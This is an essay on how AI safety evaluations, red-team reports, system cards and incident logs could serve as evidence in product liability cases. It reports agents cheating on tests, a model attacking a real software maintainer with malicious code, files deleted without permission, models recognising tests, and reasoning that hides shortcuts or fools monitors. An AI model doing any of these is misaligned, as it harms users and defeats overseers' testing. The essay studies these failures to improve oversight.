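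The missing data could also have mattered earlier in a European case. If the court had ordered Tesla to disclose it and Tesla had wrongly answered that it did not exist, Article 10(2)(a) would have required the court to presume that the car was defective, provided that the data was relevant and at Tesla's disposal. The provision does not mention intent, so an honest mistake might not have excused Tesla. The family would still have needed to show that the data existed, and in the Florida case that took a forensic expert.

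## How much can a safety evaluation show about an AI product in use?

Even if a developer keeps all its test data and hands it over, the court still has to decide how much the results show about the product people used. A safety evaluation measures how often one version of a system failed on the inputs the testers chose, so any claim about other versions or other inputs is an inference.

In a test of the medicines assistant, a person or a second AI model grades each answer as safe or dangerous, and the failure rate is the share graded dangerous. That rate applies to real patients only if the test questions resemble what patients ask, the grader recognizes dangerous answers, the tested system is the one patients use, and the model behaves the same way outside tests. If the concern is deliberate misuse, the testers must also try as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous answers.

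### What does a clean result rule out?

If the assistant's true failure rate is p and the test runs are independent, its chance of passing all n runs is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the assistant would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
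|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect assistant would also produce 3,000 clean runs, so a claimant can't treat the limit as an estimate and argue that the assistant fails 1,000 times in a million. But if the developer has to prove that its product is safe enough, the failure rates that the test can't rule out count against the developer. Suppose the court decides that the public may expect no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000. The developer would then need about 300,000 clean runs, and 3,000 would be far too few.

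Independence is harder to achieve than it sounds. A developer could reach 3,000 runs by asking 30 questions 100 times each. The repeats show how much the model's answers to the same question vary, but they reveal little about questions that aren't on the list. For new questions, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

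The same caution applies to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

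A gap that wide is very unlikely to be luck, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, could easily be. The 25 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask agents to do, and not a random one, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. The tracker is therefore better evidence of which model cheats more than of how often either would cheat for a paying customer.

### Why does a low average say little about one accident?

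A model's average cheating rate can be low even if it cheats often in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. If a family's agent deleted their photographs while tidying a folder, the rate for the shared-store scenario would be much more informative than the average.

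A low average failure rate can also be of little help in deciding what caused a particular accident, even if it helps show that the product is safe enough in general. Suppose tests show that the boiler controller overrides its temperature limit on one evening in a million, and one evening scalding water comes out of the tenant's tap. The court then needs to know how likely the other explanations are. If a valve of that type sticks on one evening in ten million, and nothing else could have overheated the water, the controller is ten times as likely as the valve to be the cause.

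### Does the test measure the danger it is named after?

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs individually. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the other passes they had, for instance, found published solutions online or read the answer from the test's own files. An earlier check by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from a similar set of tasks.

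A model might score well on a test only because it saw the answers in training or could look them up. In a hacking test, this makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. In an exam on drug interactions, it would make a medicines assistant look safer than it is. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

A clean result can mislead in another way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, came across this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. The model targeted a real software maintainer unconnected to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

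In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out whether this was a one-off. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they examined its written reasoning for why it had stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the log for stopping |
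|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack was outside the task or would do harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues note that models that hold back because an attack looks difficult might attack more often where attacking is easier, a possibility a court would miss if it saw only the scores.

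A clean result for one danger is also little evidence about another. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage and confirmed no cases. That is useful evidence about sabotage under those conditions, but it is no evidence about painkillers. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker raise a similar problem. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. That may well be true, but the test covers ordinary tasks, so a claimant injured in a high-stakes setting would need more evidence.

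### Short tests and long tasks

Testers like short tests because they are cheap to run and easy to grade, but people use assistants and agents for much longer. Scores can be lower in longer conversations. Adam Raine's parents, for example, cite scores of 100% on single messages and 73.5% on longer dialogues.

The UK AISI investigation includes a more direct test. When an AI agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier work into a summary so that it can continue. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With each edited summary, they both asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise and let it carry on with the task, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed.

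With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also tried adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs anyway. (With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%.)

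Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test of direct questions about the very point where its conduct was worst. The developer of the medicines assistant could be misled in the same way by asking it whether people with kidney disease should take a painkiller less often. A correct answer shows that the model has the information, but not that the model will use it 200 messages into a conversation about something else.

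Longer tests also have limits. Claude Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit during the simulated exercises, and its 8% might have been higher if it could have continued. The finding also comes from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence on how far it extends to other situations. The finding is still a good reason to ask how long the tested conversations were.

### How often does the grader get it wrong?

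People can't read two million transcripts, so developers usually have another AI model grade them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both AI graders and human inspectors can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This works for planted shortcuts, but developers can't plant every piece of bad medical advice a model might give.

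If the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of dangerous answers, instead of 0.1%. This assumes that the grader misses answers at random. If it doesn't account for the effect of kidney disease on dosing, it will pass every answer that is wrong for that reason, and extra runs won't expose the errors.

A grader's false alarms can hurt the developer by inflating the reported failure rate. Suppose 3 of 3,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader flags all 3 along with 1% of the safe ones. The report would show about 33 failures, of which about 30 are safe answers. A developer that never checked its grader's work could disclose a failure rate about eleven times the true rate.

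Evaluators usually check an automated grader by comparing its judgments with human ones on a sample. UK AISI did this for the monitor it used to detect cheating in its cyber tests. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured how many known cases it missed, but still described the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but also warned that its review tool could have missed others.

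Even a large search can miss serious incidents if it leaves out some transcripts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A court should therefore ask which transcripts a search covered as well as how accurate the grader was.

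### Which system did the testers test?

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated exercises, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. A developer sued over Mythos 5 could not rely on the result for Mythos 5.1, nor could a claimant injured by Mythos 5.1 rely on the result for Mythos 5. Results can also differ between models from the same family in the same month. Gray Swan's reports from November 2026 give a cheating rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

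The model is also only part of the product. A company may add standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, tools such as web search, and filters that block dangerous requests. Each can change the failure rate. In the Dreadnode study, stern warnings in the instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although warnings made it worse in four models.

Testers sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and notes that the cyber safeguards Anthropic deploys with generally released models were off.

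Nine in 43 is about 21%, but a claimant could not present that as the failure rate of a consumer product that ships with the safeguards on. To show that the safeguards would have stopped the attacks, the developer would have to repeat the exercise with them switched on. Safeguards that look for users asking for help with hacking might not catch an agent that starts hacking on its own.

### How hard did the testers try?

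For harms that come from deliberate misuse, how much a clean result shows depends on how strong the attack was. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models' safeguards. In its November 2026 event, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. The others, about three in four, found no failures, some of them probably after little effort.

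If a developer hires one red-teamer for a week and the red-teamer finds no way through, the developer may just have hired one of the three. The number of attempts matters too. In an earlier competition with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. At that rate, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts has a roughly even chance of never succeeding.

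GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in November, when 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded. A court comparing products should give its developer credit for that result. But someone who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluation results also depend on computing power. Testers usually cap how much an agent may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A developer that tests its agent under a low cap and sells it with a higher one has tested a weaker product than its customers bought.

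### What if the model recognises the test?

Unlike most products, AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as their reasoning logs show. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can distort results. A model may infer that its surroundings are simulated and go ahead with an attack because nobody real could get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. Or it may infer that its conduct is being tested and hold back, so the test understates the danger.

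GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet. Even in a simulation, though, an attack was outside the task it had been given. The July incident is a reason not to dismiss such results altogether, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

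Anthropic's newer models may be examples of the second. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model keeps to its intended limits). The later models' runs did so much more often, and those models also attacked far less. Either Anthropic's training made them safer or they became better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

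This is a problem for a developer that has to prove its product was not defective. Its best evidence might be that the new version had no failures in 3,000 runs. If the log shows that the model suspected a test in half of them, the claimant can argue that only the other 1,500 count, which doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. Even 1,500 may be too many, because the model may suspect a test without the log showing it. OpenAI has also found that its models increasingly reason about tests and oversight, and warns that this reasoning may not remain visible in what they write.

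A model's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem for some claims than for others. It matters most where the model could behave differently in use, as with an agent that can either respect a limit or ignore it. An assistant that lacks the information that a painkiller is dangerous for people with weak kidneys will get the question wrong whether or not it detects a test. Tests should therefore predict errors from missing information in use better than they predict failures to respect limits.

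### Can a court trust the model's logged reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can save it. A log containing "the user has kidney disease, so I should recommend eight hours" is tempting evidence because it seems to show both that the assistant was right and why.

Google's experience is a reason for caution. Its *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the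 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor who looked for shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning could have found 888 of every 1,000 at the start of training but only 636 at the end, so she might have reported an improvement while the model was getting worse.

The penalty seems to have been the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The 36.4% comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so it isn't a figure for Gemini 4 Argon or any other product. The result does show that training can create a mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. A court could fairly ask any developer that relies on reasoning logs whether its training ever rewarded or penalised their content.

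Researchers at OpenAI still find the logs valuable. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe monitoring them as effective for detecting misbehaviour, but possibly fragile as training methods change and systems grow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is gloomier in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning.)

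The logs from the UK AISI experiments show two further ways in which a model's written reasoning can mislead evaluators. First, a model can do harm without writing about it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Second, a model can write an invalid justification that seems sound. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid justifications that the researchers found favoured carrying on. Such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, which found that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have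 made it seem justified.

Asking the model about its behavior afterwards is no better. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that had taken banned shortcuts said that doing so was wrong less than half the time when questioned.

An incriminating log entry is strong evidence, because it can show that the system registered a danger and went ahead. A clean log is much weaker evidence and should not outweigh a record of what the system did, such as recommending four hours, however sensible the reasoning above that answer looks.

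### Courts accept imperfect evidence about drugs and cars

A developer can reply that no product's safety evidence would meet this standard. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure can't rule out the same 0.1% rate. Drug trials often exclude people with kidney disease, and crash tests cover only a few of the collisions that happen on real roads. Courts still consider such evidence and decide how much weight it deserves, as the German judges did with the burst tests on ceramic hip liners.

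A developer doesn't have to prove that its assistant never fails, only that it is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and a large test on realistic questions can provide much of the statistical evidence for that. This evidence can even be better than a drug trial's in some respects. A developer that has kept the right version can replay a user's conversation 10,000 times, whereas a patient can take a drug for the first time only once. The developer can also use sample sizes that would be too expensive for a drug company.

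The comparison with drug trials is weaker in other respects. A tablet's formula doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas a hosted model may change several times a year. Drug trials follow a plan written in advance that regulators can inspect, while AI developers largely choose their own tests and often their own graders. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

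Test results are misleading if a product behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. Measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads showed that they polluted more than in the tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model may learn in training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. The nearest equivalent of a road test for a chatbot is to grade a random sample of real conversations, with the users' names removed. This gives the model no test to recognise, though the privacy problems are considerable and the grader can still make mistakes.

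## Which evaluation records could plausibly rebut the presumption?

The records most likely to rebut the presumption are tests of the danger that caused the damage, run on the version the claimant used, together with a complete log of the incident. The documents developers most often publish, such as system cards and benchmark scores, will seldom be enough. Good records can also help before any presumption arises, when the developer only has to leave the judge in doubt about the fact that would trigger it.

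### What makes a record persuasive?

A judge or court-appointed expert will first want to know whether the developer tested for the danger that caused the damage. A test can cover a similar danger without covering that one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July 2026, states that Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was good at finishing tasks without overwriting a user's changes to files. Within a week, users were reporting that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026), a programming and AI blogger, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on the most common cause. The model had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting programs use to find a user's personal files, and had then deleted the personal files by mistake. This failure has little to do with preserving a user's edits, so the good test result was weak evidence that the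 model would avoid it.

The developer must also have tested the product with the safeguards that the claimant had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions in workplace tests was 2.9% without OpenAI's instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and 0.0% with them. Users get those instructions by default, so the 0.0% figure is more relevant for most of them, but it would be badly misleading for a customer whose product lacked the instructions.

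Realistic tasks matter because the court is interested in how the product behaves for customers. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Conversely, if a developer's questions were unusually easy, its clean result may not hold for real customers.

A low failure rate is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. OpenAI's table of workplace tests gives percentages without run counts, and some of the smallest non-zero figures are 0.3%. If 0.3% represents a single failure, that test had about 330 runs. Even zero failures in 330 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.9%.

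An expert will also ask whether the developer set its testing plan in advance. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 1,000 on average, and its developer runs ten tests of 1,000 tasks each. Each test has a 37% chance of showing no deletions, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. If the developer reports only that test, its report is accurate but misleads the court about how often the agent deletes files.

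A plan that states the number of runs and defines a failure makes this much harder. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks developers whether they can show that they wrote the plan before testing, for example with a hash. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a document, and changing one word of the document changes the code. If the developer publishes the hash before testing, an expert can later confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

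The results must also be complete. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only the tests it ran with safeguards on. They cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A developer should therefore list every relevant test it ran on the version in dispute, including any it abandoned, and submit that list.

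Finally, a result is easier to trust when the tester is independent. A developer's own staff choose the tasks, the grader and when to stop, and each choice can improve the result without anyone lying. But independence can't make up for testing the wrong version. Andon Labs, which has AI agents run simulated vending-machine businesses, tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic expresses regret in its system card that it couldn't give Andon the final version.

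A narrow assignment also limits independence. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the days before and after.

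An evaluation record is close to irrelevant if the developer tested for the wrong danger or on a very different version of the system, however many runs there were and whoever carried them out. A record with no fixed plan or independent tester is weaker but still relevant, and the court can have its own expert repeat the test.

### Which kinds of record come closest?

System cards have the advantage that developers usually write them before anyone sues, but they cover many dangers briefly and the details can change. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark, almost three weeks after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. The company also added a warning, which a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

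System cards may help claimants more than developers. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes still engages in "reckless or destructive actions". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down work in progress and may have destroyed unsaved changes. A developer that submits its card as evidence that its agent is safe should expect questions about passages like these.

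Benchmark scores are usually even less specific. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. Answers earn points for meeting a list of criteria, and the score is adjusted for length, so it isn't a rate of dangerous answers. A medicines assistant could score higher than its predecessor and still give just as many wrong doses. The scores are more useful for comparing an assistant with its rivals, since a court may consider what comparable products achieve.

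Red-team reports are good evidence about attacks. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result would be relevant to a claim that a hidden instruction in an email made an agent delete someone's photographs, but it would add almost nothing if nobody had attacked the agent.

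A hazard-specific test measures one danger directly. Anthropic's test for destructive actions puts the agent halfway through a difficult task, short of time and unable to reach a human. Claude Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of the runs. The scenario was designed to elicit such actions, so the rate might be lower in ordinary use. But a second AI model simulated the computer's responses, and real computers may cause mistakes that a simulation doesn't. A program can detect file deletion by comparing a folder before and after each run, so nobody has to rely on an AI grader's opinion, as they would with medical advice.

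Outside evaluations may be more candid about their limits. In one, testers checked whether two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview would sabotage safety research. When the testers placed the model partway through an act of sabotage, the earlier version continued it in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Neither version started any sabotage unprompted, but the testers advised caution about that result because the models could often recognise a test. A court would probably trust such a report more because of its warnings, but the warnings also make it weaker evidence of safety.

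A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a file-handling agent, the main claim might be that customers will not lose files they wanted to keep. The developer would support it with narrower claims: the agent rarely chooses to delete such files, a filter asks for confirmation first, and deleted files stay in the recycle bin for 30 days. An expert can check each claim separately. If the recycle bin doesn't work on shared drives, for example, the expert knows which part of the argument fails. The developer writes the argument, so it can be no stronger than the tests supporting it.

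Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tasks. OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour whenever customers' versions of GPT-6 Astra use tools, such as programs that edit files. A developer with such a system could count how many folders its agent tidied in a year and how often it deleted something it should have kept. The count of wrongful deletions will be too low if the monitor misses some, and customers' complaints won't reveal all of those, since a family may not notice for months that its photographs are missing.

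Before releasing a model, OpenAI approximates real use by having the model write the last reply in past conversations. OpenAI tested this method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100, but not to settle a case where the rates are close.

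Incident logs and the analysis based on them concern the event itself. According to Sottiaux's explanation, the files were usually deleted when the user had given the agent full access to the computer and had not turned on the protections that confine it or review its commands. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac, acknowledged using full-access mode. A developer could use such findings to argue that the user was partly at fault. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even in the unprotected mode, which would make that argument harder.

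Public incident databases are a poor substitute for the developer's log. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the deletions as an AI incident, but an AI system wrote the reasons for that classification from a news article. The entry shows that people reported a problem but doesn't show what happened on a particular computer.

In a replay, testers put the agent back in the situation that led to the damage and let it run again many times. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had taken a destructive action. It cut off each session just before that action and let both models choose what to do next. Each model acted destructively less than half the time, which suggests that the behaviour was far from certain even in the same situation. Mythos Preview acted destructively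 less often than Opus 4.6, but the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

Replays of agents are hard to make realistic because an agent changes the computer as it works. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the computer's responses. It tested the replays by having GPT-5.6 Sol try to tell them from the original sessions, and Sol identified the replay as the original 42% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the two had been indistinguishable.

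Each record's usefulness depends on the route the claimant takes. On the failure-to-disclose route, the most important factor is whether the developer has produced the record the court ordered. This table covers the other three routes and assumes each record concerns the right version.

| Record | Breach of a safety requirement | Obvious malfunction | Excessive difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Little help | Almost no help | Little help |
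| Benchmark scores | Some help if the rule concerns the same ability | Almost no help | Little help |
| Red-team report | Helpful for cybersecurity rules | Little help | Helpful if an attack caused the damage |
| Hazard-specific test | Very helpful if it measures what the rule requires | Little help | Very helpful |
| Outside evaluation | Very helpful if it measures what the rule requires | Little help | Very helpful if it covers the same danger |
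| Safety case | Helps an expert find the evidence | Little help | Helps an expert find the evidence |
| Monitoring after release | Helpful | Little help | Very helpful |
| Incident log | Helpful, and some rules require one | Often decisive, for either side | Helpful, because it makes the facts easier to prove |
| Replay | Helpful if it measures what the rule requires | Helpful mainly for finding another cause | Very helpful |

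The middle column contains little help because the claimant on that route has already pointed to a specific event, and statistics about other events can't show that that one didn't happen.

### Reporting standards and outside audits

No official standard yet covers how developers should prepare a safety evaluation for a product liability suit, but several recent proposals would give a court much of what it needs. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer states the exact model version it tested, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. It also explains what result would have disproved its conclusion, whether it registered that condition in advance, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

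McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though they expect it to extend easily to other fields. It covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still report a useless test. An expert could at least tell from the report that the test was useless. STREAM recommends giving details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent body, which then confirms them in the report. A court could use a similar arrangement for red-team prompts.

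In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to define in advance what they are measuring, to imitate real use as far as practical, and to record every change to the test and its effect on the results. It also advises them to check automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

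The network's guidance leaves out several kinds of evaluation that would matter most in court, including red-teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as how likely an agent is to delete files without permission. The network notes that many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for the rest. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. But the Code covers large-scale risks, which seldom include harms such as the loss of a family's photographs.

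Outside auditing goes further than testing because auditors also examine how a company works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

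This scale could help a judge decide how much weight to give an audit. A court that receives an AAL-1 report would still have to trust much of the developer's own account. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit from January would then lapse if the developer replaced the model in February. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and so have an interest in more auditing, but the argument about changing systems is still sound.

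Industry is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence, but it recommends them only "where appropriate". That gives developers wide discretion over when to allow them.

More audit reports may soon exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. An auditor who reviews a company's controls may never test whether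 its agent deletes photographs. Such a report would be better evidence of the company's diligence than of whether the product in dispute was defective, unless it included test results for that product.

### An invented case: the deleted photo archive

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a mother asks an AI agent on the family laptop to "tidy up the photo folder and free some space". The agent deletes all 21,000 photos and bypasses the recycle bin. The family has no backup and pays 1,400 euros to a data recovery firm, which recovers a third of the photos. The mother sues the developer for the 1,400 euros. She argues that the deletion was an obvious malfunction or, alternatively, that a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

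The mother's request is ordinary, and a developer in 2028 could hardly call it unforeseeable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains that coding agents work on a user's computer with the user's own privileges and decide which files to access. OpenAI warned in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, that simple instructions like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations.

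#### The thin file

In the first version of the case, the developer submits only a system card and benchmark scores. The card reports a destructive-action rate of 0.3% in simulated office tasks, but the developer ran those tests on an earlier version, with the deletion confirmation message switched off. The benchmarks measure how well the model writes code.

Neither document helps much with the claim of obvious malfunction, because neither concerns the family's laptop. The mother has the laptop's command history, which shows that the agent deleted the whole folder. The developer can only argue that she asked for more space and that the deletion provided it. A judge is unlikely to accept that someone who asks for a tidy photo folder wants all the photos deleted.

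The developer's sparse records may even strengthen her alternative claim. She can't use them to work out how often the agent she used deletes files, and running a large test herself would cost far more than 1,400 euros. If other users have reported similar losses, she can reasonably argue that a defect is likely, and the developer has almost no evidence to the contrary. If the developer has better records and withholds them despite a court order, she has another ground for the presumption.

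#### The full file

In the second version, the developer had tested the agent the mother used, with the same settings, on 6,000 different folder tasks. It drew the tasks at random from the kinds of requests customers make and registered its test plan beforehand. In two runs, the agent deleted files nobody had asked it to delete. The developer submits the logs of all 6,000 runs and of the family's session. It also submits a report from an outside laboratory, which ran 1,500 tasks of its own on the same version and found no unrequested deletions.

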